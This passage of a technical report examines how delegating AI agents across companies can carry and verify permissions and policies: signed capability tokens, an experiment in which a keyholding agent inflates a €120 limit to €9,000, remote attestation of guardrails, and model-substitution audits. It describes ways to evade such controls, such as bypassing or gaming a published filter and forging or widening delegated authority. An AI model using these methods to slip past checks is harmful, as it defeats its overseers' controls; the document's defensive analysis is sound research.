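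The root block sets the maximum permissions for all later blocks. The orchestrating agent can add a delegation block without contacting the user's system, but it can't alter the root block, because that would invalidate the user's signature.

The specialist then sends the token to a search server with its request. The server looks up the public key of the user's system and verifies every signature. It checks that the delegation block grants no more than the root block, that search is among the permitted tools, that the chain isn't too long and that the token hasn't expired. If any check fails, the server refuses the request. It would refuse a request to send email, even though the user allowed email, because the orchestrating agent left email out of the delegation block.

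*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar design that checks the chain from the last agent back to the root. If an agent tries to widen a permission, the design treats the token as invalid rather than just refusing the request. It also rechecks the whole chain every time, even if an earlier check succeeded.

After the search, the specialist can add the completion block. Its signature proves who reported the result and the cost, but not that they are correct. AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside reviewer add a signature after checking the work, but doesn't require it. Without that added signature, a reader has little reason to believe the result.

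Every delegation block must also include a reason for the delegation. A server rejects the token if this field is empty, but it can't check whether the reason is true, just as it couldn't check a purpose stated in an A2A message.

### Who can forge a token?

AIP builds on two older designs that differ in who could forge a permission. Macaroons (2014) rely on a shared secret key K, which the issuer uses to compute a code from the token's identifier, t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Anyone with the key can calculate an HMAC, but nobody can feasibly reverse it. To add a restriction, the holder uses the old code as the key for a new one, t₁ = HMAC(t₀, restriction), and passes on only t₁. The next agent can add more restrictions, but it can't remove this one because it can't recover t₀.

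A server checks the token by repeating the calculation, which requires K. But a server that has K can also create a new token with any permissions. This may be acceptable inside one company. If the insurer gave K to company B and the photograph tool's operator, however, each of them could issue permissions in the insurer's name.

Biscuit tokens solve this problem with public-key signatures. The insurer signs the token with a private key that it never shares, and company B checks the signature with the public key, which can't create new signatures. Holders can still add restrictions without contacting the insurer. These restrictions can also be more detailed, because Biscuit has a small language for rules that combine several conditions.

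The Delegation Capability Tokens that Tomašev and colleagues suggest could use either macaroons or Biscuit. A delegating agent would add restrictions to its credential for, say, a Google Drive server, so that the next agent could read one project folder and do nothing else. Later agents could add further restrictions. Prakash describes the tokens as building on macaroons and so treats them as subject to the shared-secret problem, but a version based on Biscuit would avoid it. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has built the tokens, which Tomašev and colleagues offer only as an illustration.

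| Design | What a server needs to check a token | Could that server forge one? | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | The issuer's secret key | Yes | An established token format |
| Biscuit | The issuer's public key | No | A token format with software libraries, but no standard way to look up identities or send tokens over MCP or A2A |
| Delegation Capability Tokens | A secret or public key, depending on the design | Only in a macaroon version | A suggestion without software |
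| Agent Identity Protocol | The signers' public keys | No | Open-source software in Python and Rust |

AIP uses Biscuit for chains of several agents and adds a way to look up identities. It also specifies where the token goes in each protocol. In A2A, for example, the token goes in the task's metadata, where company B's software will find it only if company B has installed AIP.

The tokens are small and quick to check. A token for a single hop is 356 bytes, and each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the longer version. After five delegations, a token is under 2.5 kilobytes and takes less than a millisecond to check. Prakash also timed ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to an average of 2.7 seconds, or 0.09% of the total. All of these tests ran on one laptop or desktop machine, so they leave out network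 delays between companies, but speed is probably not a good reason to avoid such tokens.

AIP also rejected all 600 attempts to break its rules, but these were only six different attacks, each of which Prakash repeated 100 times. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six: widening a permission, reusing an expired token, checking against the wrong key and altering the token. They missed a delegation beyond the permitted depth and a delegation without a stated reason, because they have no rules about either. The tests show that the software does what its design requires against known attacks, but not how it would handle an attack that Prakash didn't think of.

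*InterSAGE* (2026), which presents a rival design, points out that AIP wouldn't catch an operator that widened an agent's powers beyond those its developer first gave it, because AIP starts each chain from a single issuer. This could matter to the insurer if company B buys its document agent from another firm and then changes what the agent may do.

AIP's longer tokens let agents delegate without asking a central server each time. South contrasts this with token exchange, where the central server adds delay but makes it easier to control policy and withdraw permissions. AIP handles withdrawal mostly by keeping tokens valid for less than an hour.

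### How a €120 limit became €9,000

Donno and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested the danger of a shared key in a case similar to the insurance example. They built a chain of four participants to handle an invented medical claim: a reimbursement client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. The patient's agent states the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the treatment and the permitted action. The hospital's agent checks the claim and passes it on, and the insurer's agent decides whether to accept it.

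The complete system has two main protections. Each agent signs its request with a private key, so the next agent can confirm who sent it. A separate record of the original authorisation travels down the whole chain, protected by an HMAC whose key the participants share. Both contain numbers that the system accepts only once, to stop anyone from reusing an old request or authorisation.

The team tried 15 kinds of alteration, such as changing the amount, impersonating the sender, adding an unauthorised participant and presenting expired evidence. The system rejected 14 and accepted one, in which the team expanded the hospital agent's scope to include permission to approve the reimbursement.

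It did so because the delegation path check only verifies that the right participants appear in the right order and that the path ends at the insurer. It doesn't compare each agent's permissions with those of the agent before it, so a valid path does not imply Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i). An insurer could therefore have an accurate list of every participant that handled a claim and still not notice that one of them had gained a permission along the way.

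Donno and colleagues ran this test on the path check alone. An outsider couldn't exploit the gap in the full system, because the HMAC would reveal any change made by someone without the shared key.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had that key, as the design requires for any participant that adds to the record. The patient's agent had authorised at most €120. The hospital's agent raised the limit to €9,000, recalculated the code with the shared key and signed its own request in the normal way. The insurer's agent accepted the claim because every check passed.

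The cryptography worked correctly here. A valid HMAC proves only that someone with the key produced the record, not that the record still matches what the originator authorised. The insurer's agent therefore depends on every keyholder being honest, though it may treat the record as if it only had to trust the patient's agent. The hospital's signature proves only that the hospital sent the altered request, so it doesn't help either.

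The two results need different fixes. Comparing permissions at each hop would have caught the added approval power. It wouldn't reliably stop a dishonest keyholder, who could rewrite the earlier permissions to match. To prevent that, the patient's agent would have to sign the €120 limit with its own private key, and the signature would have to stay with the claim. The hospital could then add a lower limit but couldn't create a valid signature for €9,000. Biscuit and AIP work this way.

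The protections increased the data in each request from 513 to 3,870 bytes and took a median of about 5 milliseconds to process, excluding network time. All four participants knew the fixed chain in advance, whereas real agents may choose a subagent during a task. The experiment is one of the few to test A2A itself, and the shared-key result would apply to a chain of any length.

### Which of the insurer's rules fit in a token?

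If the insurer and company B avoid shared keys and both install AIP, the claims agent can send the file with signed permissions that narrow with each delegation. Some of the insurer's rules fit this format very well, but others hardly fit.

| Rule | What the token can contain | What a server can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than €2,000 | The maximum amount | Whether a payment is larger |
| Pay only the customer | The customer's account number | Whether the account matches |
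| Finish by Friday | An expiry time | Whether the time has passed |
| Open only this claim's file | The file's identifier | Whether the request is for another file |
| Have a qualified person review a refusal | A requirement for a signed approval | Whether the right person signed, but not how carefully they read the letter |
| Refuse to write a certain kind of content | A label or an instruction | Nothing, unless a person or model judges the text |
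| Do not use the result in a political campaign | A stated purpose | Whether a purpose is present, but not whether it is true |

The first four rules limit access to something that a server controls, such as money or files. The server can compare each request with the token and refuse anything the token doesn't allow. This check doesn't require understanding the claim, and it works regardless of which provider's model made the request or how that model was trained. If an attacker tricked company B's agent into requesting €9,000, the insurer's payment system would still refuse to pay more than €2,000.

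The token limits only actions that go through a server that checks it. If company B's agent sends letters through the insurer's mail server, the insurer can withhold permission to send them. If the agent uses company B's mail server, the insurer's token has no effect unless company B has set that server to check it. The token can limit the agent to the photographs in one file, but it can't control what happens to them after that. The agent can pass copies to the photograph tool, whose operator can send them to provider C.

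The insurer could partly enforce Provider A's review rule through permissions. It could require all letters to go through its own mail server and let only its claims handlers send them. Company B's agent would then have to return every letter as a draft, even if it hadn't been told about the rule. The restriction would need to cover all letters because the server can't reliably distinguish refusals from other letters. For example, an agent could send a refusal under the heading "update on your claim" without meaning to avoid the review.

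The server could instead release a letter once a claims handler has signed that exact text. The signature would prove approval and be good evidence of who accepted responsibility. But provider A asks for review by someone qualified to judge the result, and a signature is weaker evidence of that, because a handler can sign without reading. South expects users who face thousands of requests to start approving them by reflex, and Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about people who oversee long delegation chains.

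Signed permissions work better for some conditions in usage policies. Anthropic allows security testing if the system's owner has authorised it. The owner could sign a statement that lists the system, the tester and the dates, and each agent could pass it on. A testing tool could then block attacks on any other system. The statement could also help a cautious subagent on another provider's model, provided that software checks the signature and reports the result to the model. Otherwise, the subagent has only the delegating agent's claim that the test is legitimate.

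Rules about content are harder because a model can write a sentence without a server's permission. Even if the insurer put a label such as "no medical advice" in a token and every agent passed it on unchanged, someone would still have to judge whether a particular paragraph was medical advice. Zhang and colleagues found that models give different answers to such questions even when they have the full text of a provider's rules.

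Besides permissions, the tokens in *SentinelAgent* (2026) contain a description of the user's intent, in words and as a list of numbers that software can compare, and labels for the security controls that apply. This could preserve the purpose of a task, which a chain of short instructions would otherwise lose. But matching an action to an intent requires a judgement about meaning, unlike checking whether €500 is less than €2,000. And the labels come from a US government catalogue of security controls, which wasn't written for rules such as OpenAI's ban on campaigning.

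These systems mostly do not cover how an agent uses its permissions. Prakash places harmful use of a permitted tool outside AIP's scope, and Trujillo excludes agent behaviour altogether. South distinguishes what an agent may access from how it uses that access, which needs other controls. For example, a company might let an agent read its customer database but use a filter to hide personal details before they reach the model.

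A novelist's agent running on Claude could give a subagent on Grok a token that lets it read only chapter 12, for ten minutes. The subagent could stay within those limits and pass every check on the token, yet still return an explicit scene that Anthropic's policy forbids.

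## Can a subagent prove which policy governs it?

The insurer's payment system can block a €9,000 payment whatever instructions company B's agent received, but it can't inspect the rules that provider B's model followed when writing the letter. Company B can describe those rules on a signed card, but the signature proves only that company B made the statement. To check whether the statement is true, the insurer needs evidence about software it can't read, running on a computer it doesn't own.

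### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose company B's agent reports that policy P governs it. That statement combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Part of the claim | In the insurance example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model runs | Provider B's current model reads the file, not a cheaper substitute | A fingerprint of the weights, or tests of the answers |
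| Which instructions and filters surround it | Company B's code holds every refusal for review, and provider B's filter reads the output | A fingerprint of the prompt, the filter and the code that connects them |
| Whether they applied to this request | The filter and the hold covered this customer's letter | A signed record that links them to this file and this letter |
| Whether they make the model behave as P says | Refusals really do wait for a claims handler | Tests, audits and experience |

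A machine can sign a statement about which software ran on which request, but not about what that software will do with files nobody has tried yet. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly argue in *AI Identity* that a credential establishing what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because models can answer the same input differently each time. They also point out that a model card, in which a developer describes a model's training, intended use and test results, has no cryptographic link to the model the developer deploys.

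The evidence is split between two companies. Provider B holds the weights and runs its own filters, while company B writes the system prompt and the code that controls the agent's tools. Neither can confirm what the other does, so a complete proof needs at least one statement from each. The photograph tool adds two more companies that would need to provide statements.

Whether company B has accepted provider B's usage policy is a separate and easier matter. An account record or a contract settles it.

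### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check which program is running on a distant machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer where code runs in isolation. Even the cloud company that owns the machine shouldn't be able to read or alter that code. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data and encryption keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing".

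Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the basic procedure. With a challenge added, as other designs do, it would work like this between the insurer and company B:

1. Company B loads a program f into the TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. This fingerprint is the measurement, m.
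2. The insurer's software sends a request x and a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
3. The program produces an answer r. It asks the hardware for a report that contains m, the challenge and d = Hash(x, r), a fingerprint of this request and this answer.
4. The hardware signs the report with a protected key. The chip's manufacturer or the cloud company vouches for that key.
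5. The insurer's software checks the signature and the challenge, recomputes d from the file it sent and the letter it received, and compares m with a known good value.

The signature check fails if the report comes from an ordinary computer, and the challenge check fails if company B reuses an old report. d won't match if company B attaches a genuine report to a different letter, and m won't match if it has changed the program.

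If company B publishes the program's source code, the insurer can build the program and compute the known good value, m, on its own. Otherwise, it needs to get the value from someone it trusts.

Even with these checks, company B could run the attested program properly and also keep a copy of the customer's file on an ordinary server. To prevent this, the program can create an encryption key inside the TEE and include the key's fingerprint in the report. The insurer encrypts the file with that key, and only the attested program can open it. A2A messages usually travel over HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol. The IETF draft *OpenHTTPA* (2026) notes that no standard protocol at that level links hardware reports to HTTP sessions. The draft would put both sides' reports into the opening handshake. Until a similar method becomes standard, the insurer and company B would have to agree on their own.

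All of this depends on the hardware, because an attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip could forge any report. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that dependence by establishing facts about a computation through mathematics alone, but Jin and colleagues say they require a prohibitive amount of computation.

### Proving a policy without publishing the prompts

Provider B won't want to publish its weights, and company B may not want to publish its system prompt. Attestation can work without revealing either, because an attested program can take a secret input that doesn't appear in the report.

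Provider B could publish the code of a wrapper program that loads the model, passes every request and answer through the filters, and does nothing else. The wrapper would take the weights, filters and provider's instructions as a secret input s and add h = Hash(k, s) to the report, where k is a random number that provider B keeps secret. If the hash didn't include k, a rival could guess at a short set of instructions and test each guess against the hash. If provider B reuses k, anyone who receives two reports can tell whether the configuration changed between them, but learns nothing else about it.

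By itself, h is meaningless, so someone would have to inspect the configuration under a confidentiality agreement, test it, and sign a statement that the configuration identified by h implements a particular version of provider B's usage policy. The insurer's software could then trace the letter to the report through d, the report to the configuration through h, and the configuration to a written policy through the signed statement. Provider A could also publish a list of configurations it accepts for work its customers delegate.

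Company B would need to do the same for its half, with a wrapper that holds the system prompt and the tool rules. The wrapper would also have to check provider B's report before sending the file, and include a fingerprint of that report in its own report. Otherwise the insurer would have two valid reports but no evidence that they concern the same letter.

The hardware for this exists. TEEs on ordinary processors don't protect the memory of graphics processors, which large models run on, but NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it.

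A common format for the reports is also being developed. *TRACE v0.1* defines a signed record that lists the model, its provider and version, and hashes of the weights, the attested software and a "policy bundle". It also includes whether the system enforced the policy, how many tools the agent called, and what a named verifier concluded. Anyone can check the record without contacting the issuer.

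A TRACE record would give the insurer much of the information that an Agent Card leaves out. But the policy bundle is a file of rules for the system to enforce, not the usage policy on provider B's website. The hash shows that the file hasn't changed, but someone still has to read it and decide whether it does what the usage policy requires.

### Proof that a filter ran

Jin and colleagues built the most direct test of whether a safety measure applied to a particular request. They consider a developer who advertises a guardrail (a filter or rule set around an agent) and then skips or quietly changes it. In their design, the developer puts an open-source guardrail into a wrapper program, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it. Every input, output and tool call must then pass through the wrapper.

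The team tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running GPT-5.1 on Amazon's cloud. They attacked their own system by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the report, or the answer after the program had signed for it. The checks caught all 210 attempts, as expected from sound cryptography.

Running inside the TEE made the guardrail and the agent's answers between 25% and 38% slower. Producing the report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Because the whole guardrail has to fit in protected memory, the machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a typical machine without a TEE that could run the agent. The higher price is still trivial for an insurer handling claims.

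For company B, such a proof would show that a named filter had been run on the refusal letter before it went out. The filter could be provider A's rule written as code, such as a check that holds any letter until someone approves it.

The proof doesn't cover the models, because the experiments called all of them through outside APIs. The wrapper's public code shows which API it calls, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but it can't show which weights the service runs. This applies even to Llama Guard 3, a small model that one of the filters uses to classify text as safe or unsafe, because the team called it through the model marketplace OpenRouter. Jin and colleagues let the person checking the proof decide whether to trust such services.

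### An attested identity for the whole agent

Omega, a system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), covers much more of the claim. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, which the hardware protects as a unit, and runs the model on a graphics processor with matching protection.

A user first sends Omega a challenge and receives a report on the machine, the graphics processor and a new encryption key. For each task, the user then sends a prompt, a policy and another challenge. Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and the agent developer's own policy, and stores the measurements. When the task ends, it measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines everything into one report.

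Storing the measurements matters because they are slow to produce. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. Attestation would therefore add about 26 seconds to a first request, but could add only a fraction of a second to later ones.

Omega is especially relevant to the review rule because the user's policy can limit which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and how often, and can require a person's permission for a particular call. A component outside the agent enforces the policy on every MCP and A2A call, so the model can't override it. The insurer could send a rule that allows `send_letter` only after someone agrees. The report would then prove that this rule was in force while company B's agent worked on the claim. Omega also returns the relevant part of its log, from which the insurer would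 learn that the agent had called the photograph tool.

Omega's rules apply to calls, so they can stop a letter from being sent without approval but can't detect medical advice or an erotic scene in the text. The photograph tool runs on someone else's machine, so Omega can restrict what the agent sends to it but can't attest what provider C's model does with the photographs.

Bodea and colleagues checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker who controls the network could break a protocol. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the requested configuration. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are correct. Omega's design also relies on each component continuing to behave as it did when Omega measured it, and does not defend against physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from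 timing and similar signals.

The prototype lacks the hardware barrier that, in the design, is meant to keep agents out of Omega's control software. The team also tested it without the secure startup that is supposed to anchor the chain of measurements. The main performance tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. To attest a closed model in the same way, provider B would have to run Omega itself or entrust the model's weights to someone else who runs it.

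### What InterSAGE means by "mutual attestation"

In *InterSAGE*, two agents attest to each other before they exchange any work. Each has an identity card, signed by a central registry, that lists its developer, a hash of its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. The card also lists the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. A separate program, the kernel, holds the agent's private key so that the agent never sees it.

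The claims agent's kernel checks both cards with the registry. It then generates and signs a random number, valid for 60 seconds, and sends it to company B's kernel, which checks the signature and returns a signed number of its own. This proves less than remote attestation. A valid signature shows that the sender has the card's key. The registry checks the code's hash when it issues the card, but the exchange doesn't measure what the agent is running now. Keeping the key in a TEE is optional.

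In *InterSAGE*'s published steps, each side also signs a number that it chose itself, rather than the number it receives, as in an ordinary challenge. A recorded signature might therefore work a second time within the 60 seconds if the recipient hasn't seen it before. The two sides also derive their shared secret from values that they have just sent each other, so anyone who can read the traffic can compute it. An encrypted connection would hide those values. The design is an outline that its developers expect to specify further.

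After the exchange, the two kernels work out what the session may do:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

Here S_A and S_B are the permissions on the two cards, and S_policy is what company B's access policy allows this caller. Suppose the claims agent's card allows reading claim files, writing letters and making payments, while the card of company B's agent allows reading claim files, writing letters and sending them. The session then allows only reading claim files and writing letters. Company B's agent would have to return the letter as a draft, because the claims agent isn't allowed to send letters.

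A session formed this way blocks anything that either card excludes. This is the union of refusals, the strict outcome of a chain with vetoes but not of a free choice of provider. It covers only permissions that both cards can express, such as access to files or networks. Neither card contains provider A's ban on erotica or its review rule. Allowing only what both cards permit can also block the delegated job itself, because operators often delegate a job that their own agent isn't set up to do.

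The card in *InterSAGE* has no field for the model. If company B's code calls provider B through an API, the code's hash stays the same when provider B replaces the model. But the design includes signed usage records that list the provider, model and version for each piece of work, so the insurer could at least find out afterwards whose model read the file. Company B's kernel produces these records, so they are only as reliable as that kernel.

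### Names for models, and limits on authority

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding the missing names to OpenID Connect, the sign-in system built on OAuth. An agent's identity token would have to include the agent's model and provider, and should include the model's version. The provider field is ambiguous in the same way as A2A's, because it can mean whoever "provides/hosts the agent", which here is company B.

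On their own, these fields are only declarations by the server that issues the token. The proposal recommends, but doesn't require, an attestation field that can hold a hardware report. The recipient checks the report's signature, challenge and age, and compares its measurements with known good values. These checks can verify only what the hardware measured, so if the report covers only company B's server, the model's name is still an unverified claim. The proposal has no field for a usage policy.

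*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes cA2A, a "confidential" profile of A2A, as a response to a weakness in A2A's signed cards. The cards establish who an agent claims to be but don't limit the authority that a delegating agent passes on. In cA2A, credentials narrow at each hop and carry a record of where they came from. That would help the insurer show what it had authorised company B's agent to do, but it wouldn't by itself reveal which model or filter company B used.

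Imran Siddique, one of cA2A's three designers, is also chief platform officer of OPAQUE, the company that contributed TRACE. cA2A and TRACE could complement each other, with cA2A limiting what an agent may do and a TRACE record showing what it ran.

| Proposal | Which model | Instructions and filters | This request | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' guardrail proof | Only which API the program called | The public guardrail, but not the private agent | Yes | No |
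| Omega | Yes, by hash | The agent's code, adapters and tool rules | Yes | Only limits on tool calls |
| *InterSAGE* | A signed statement after the work | A hash of the code when the registry issued the card | Signed records of actions | No |
| Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal | By name, or by measurement if a report covers it | Only if a report covers them | Only if a report covers it | No |
| TRACE | By name and hash | A hash of the policy bundle | A hash of the tool calls | No |

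### Testing a model from the outside

If provider B won't attest anything, the insurer or company B can still test whether the provider's API serves the model it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) is about auditing APIs for model substitution. The tester needs answers from a trusted copy of the model, either new or saved. It sends the same prompts to the API and checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

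This works best when the substitute is very different from the right model. A tester can usually detect a smaller model from another company within a few dozen difficult questions. A compressed copy of the right model may give nearly the same answers, so the tester may need many more prompts to tell the two apart. Closed models are even harder to test, because only provider B has a trusted copy.

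An API can also substitute a model for only some requests. Suppose it sends a share q of requests to a cheaper model, and the tester recognises a substituted answer with probability t. If the tester never raises a false alarm, the chance that n test prompts reveal nothing is

(1 − qt)^n

If the API uses a different model for 10% of requests and the tester recognises every substituted answer, 29 prompts reduce the chance of missing the substitution to below 5%. If the tester recognises only one in five substituted answers, it needs 149 prompts. A dishonest company might also spot the test prompts and send them to the right model, so the prompts should look like ordinary claims.

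These tests support the claim about which model runs on average over the testing period, but they can't show which model read a particular customer's file. They need no cooperation from provider B, and a similar test could check behaviour directly. The insurer could send company B invented insurance claims that should be refused and see whether any letter arrives without a claims handler's approval.

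### A valid report about a poor filter

An attested filter can be inaccurate. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of the false statements, but 29% of its warnings were mistaken. Every attestation report in those tests could be valid, including those for answers that the filter got wrong.

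Publishing the filter's code lets outsiders compute the known good value, but it also lets a dishonest developer search in private for wording that the filter accepts. The developer can then present a valid proof alongside a misleading answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent, and they warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. They add that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail altogether, and they suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, as the private part.

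Provider B may adjust its model, filters and instructions many times a year, and each change produces a new hash. If the insurer's software accepts only hashes that someone has already checked, claims will stall after every update until someone checks the new one. If it accepts any hash that provider B signs, the hardware still proves that provider B's approved software ran, but the insurer must again trust provider B about what that software does. Nagabhushanaradhya requires known good values to come from trustworthy sources and to stay up to date, but does not specify who those sources are.

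Forough and colleagues stress that a report is useful only to the extent that its recipient can interpret it. A claims department can't read a usage policy from a hash. Even experts may disagree about whether a configuration follows a policy, since the three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about individual answers even with the full rules in front of them. A certifier could say that a configuration passed a certain test on a certain date, which is probably the most anyone could honestly say about its behaviour.

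These difficulties multiply in longer chains. For the photographs, the insurer would want linked reports from company B, provider B, the tool's operator and provider C, each with its own hardware, known good values and update schedule. Forough and colleagues list attestation across several agents as an open problem and find no established framework that connects the existing pieces from end to end.

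### Who would sign for a policy?

The simplest alternative is a signed self-declaration. Provider B would sign a statement that names its model, its filters and the version of its usage policy, and company B would sign one about its prompt and its review step. Neither would need special hardware or have to reveal secrets. The insurer would have to take both declarations on trust, but if one turned out to be false, it would have clear evidence of who made it.

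A signature from another organisation is stronger evidence only if that organisation is independent of the agent's operator. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a "trust root" vouches for what an agent can do and publishes the keys for checking its statements, but it may also operate the agent. Company B could therefore be its own trust root, which would make its signature another self-declaration. Lotfi and colleagues avoid this by proposing that outside bodies vouch for an agent's advertised skills in signed, expiring statements. Similar statements could cover a policy.

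*A2A Trust* (2026), an individual IETF draft, describes a way to certify policies themselves. A certificate authority signs a template for each agent, and a "policy authority" countersigns later changes to the agent's policy once they have passed an automatic check. The check is done by software, so the authority can keep up with frequent updates. Software can tell whether a new policy allows an extra tool, but finding out whether a reworded prompt still makes a model hold back refusals requires testing, and a quick automatic check would probably miss a subtle change.

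An audit tests behaviour, which hardware reports don't cover. The auditor could run thousands of test claims through company B's agent, read its prompts in confidence and interview the people who are supposed to review the letters. However, the agent may change after the audit. Attestation can help, because the auditor can record the hash of what it tested. Jin and colleagues describe one version of this, "attestable audits", in which a user can verify that the model answering them has passed an audit. A changed model must be audited again, so they present their guardrail proof as more flexible.

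The auditor would need access to provider B's weights and filters, and enough standing for other companies to accept its verdict. Provider A has the expertise, but it competes with provider B and would gain power over it by deciding whose policy counts. An auditor that provider B pays has an incentive to favour provider B. An industry body might be more neutral. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over the governance of TRACE, which AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute had developed, with the technical work based at the Coalition for Secure AI. These organisations are agreeing on the form of the evidence, but they haven't offered to judge whether a policy bundle matches anyone's usage policy.

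Developers had downloaded TRACE's software almost 135,000 times within ten weeks of its launch in June, but the announcement names no model provider that issues such records to outside agents. The specification's sample record lists Anthropic as the provider and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, but only as an illustration. Anthropic published a report on confidential inference in June 2025, which Jin and colleagues cite as an example of using TEEs to keep inputs and weights secret. Keeping a customer's data secret is a different service from proving to another company's agent which policy applies, although both can use the same hardware.

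An insurer that wants proof now would do best with a subagent that runs on an open model. Company B could run Llama in a TEE with a public guardrail around it and attest the weights, the guardrail and the request together. The insurer would then depend on company B's choice of guardrail instead of the filters that a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs on its own service. If the subagent used GPT or Claude through an API, the insurer would keep those filters but would have to take the provider's word that they ran.

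## How does a model treat a request from another company's agent?

In the insurance example, provider A may have trained its model to hold back a refusal until a claims handler has read it. But the claims agent does not pass on that training when it delegates. Company B receives text and photographs, and a model that another company trained decides what to do with them.

Provider A's model can still affect the result by choosing whether to delegate, writing its limits into the request, and deciding whether to use what comes back. Doing the work itself is safest because the result then doesn't depend on company B. For example, the claims agent could send only the repair bills to company B and write the letter itself. However, the insurer's code may forward every water damage claim to company B before the model reads it, in which case provider A's training doesn't affect the handover.

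Checking the answer works only if company B's agent returns the letter as a draft. Otherwise the written limit is the only safeguard, and its effect depends on how provider B trained its model to treat text from another agent.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Instructions still have a fixed order of authority, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds this order fundamentally unchanged.

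OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the most authority to the company's own root rules, followed by its system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and some weak defaults. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, and GPT should otherwise ignore instructions in them.

The authority of a message from another company's agent depends on the role that the receiving application, not the model, assigns to it. Company B's developers could pass on the claims agent's message as a user's message, which GPT should normally obey, or as a tool result, which it shouldn't. The insurer can't see which role they chose.

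The 2025 version also covers subagents that GPT directs. It lists starting subagents, along with hacking and deception, among the high-risk activities that GPT may not undertake without explicit authorisation. If GPT does delegate, it must ensure that all subagents and third parties, and their own subagents, work under the same "scope". A scope is an agreement with the user about which goals GPT may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording it in a form with fields such as permitted tools, time limit and maximum cost. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the new one probably keeps these duties in some form.

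The requirement to "ensure" is hard to meet for a model that can only send text. GPT can write the scope into an A2A message, but A2A has no standard field for it, and GPT can't see whether company B's agent stays within it. Read literally, the clause would forbid GPT to delegate to almost any outside agent. A more workable reading is that GPT must pass the scope on, and keep the work if the other agent seems likely to ignore it. The scope consists of limits agreed with the user, so it includes a condition from OpenAI's usage policy only if someone has written it in.

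The October 2026 version adds a note that GPT should not get round restrictions or prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. This addresses the problem of free choice between providers. If GPT refuses to write a campaign speech, it shouldn't ask Claude to write it instead. But the note applies only to GPT's own actions, so an operator who sees the refusal can still send the request to Claude, and GPT may never learn of it.

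Another change may loosen GPT's approach to delegation. The 2025 version has a root rule that GPT should minimise side effects, and it counts handing work to a subagent as one of them. OpenAI has now moved this rule to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. But *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company also expanded its guidance on side effects. The effect of the move may be small, because users could already authorise many side effects by agreeing to a wider scope.

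### Anthropic's rules for Claude, and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic's equivalent document, which it uses in training Claude, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026). It names three kinds of "principal", the parties whose instructions Claude acts on: Anthropic, operators and users. A party's role in the conversation determines which kind it is, so another AI agent can be a user. Claude should treat instructions from any other source, including documents and agents that are not principals, as information and not as orders.

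When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user. Whatever they send back is only information. If company B's agent returned a letter containing an instruction to pay a repair firm at once, a claims agent running on Claude should not obey it.

Under the constitution, if an agent without the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and check it before doing anything consequential. This is an example of attenuation, since authority doesn't grow as agents pass it on. A careful Claude subagent would therefore not send a refusal just because the claims agent reported that "the handler said yes", though it would readily accept an instruction to wait.

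Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should neither follow messages meant to evade human oversight nor pass them on to other agents. This is narrower than OpenAI's note, which covers restrictions in general. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, including on tool integrations, and these could also shape how Claude treats a tool that uses another model.

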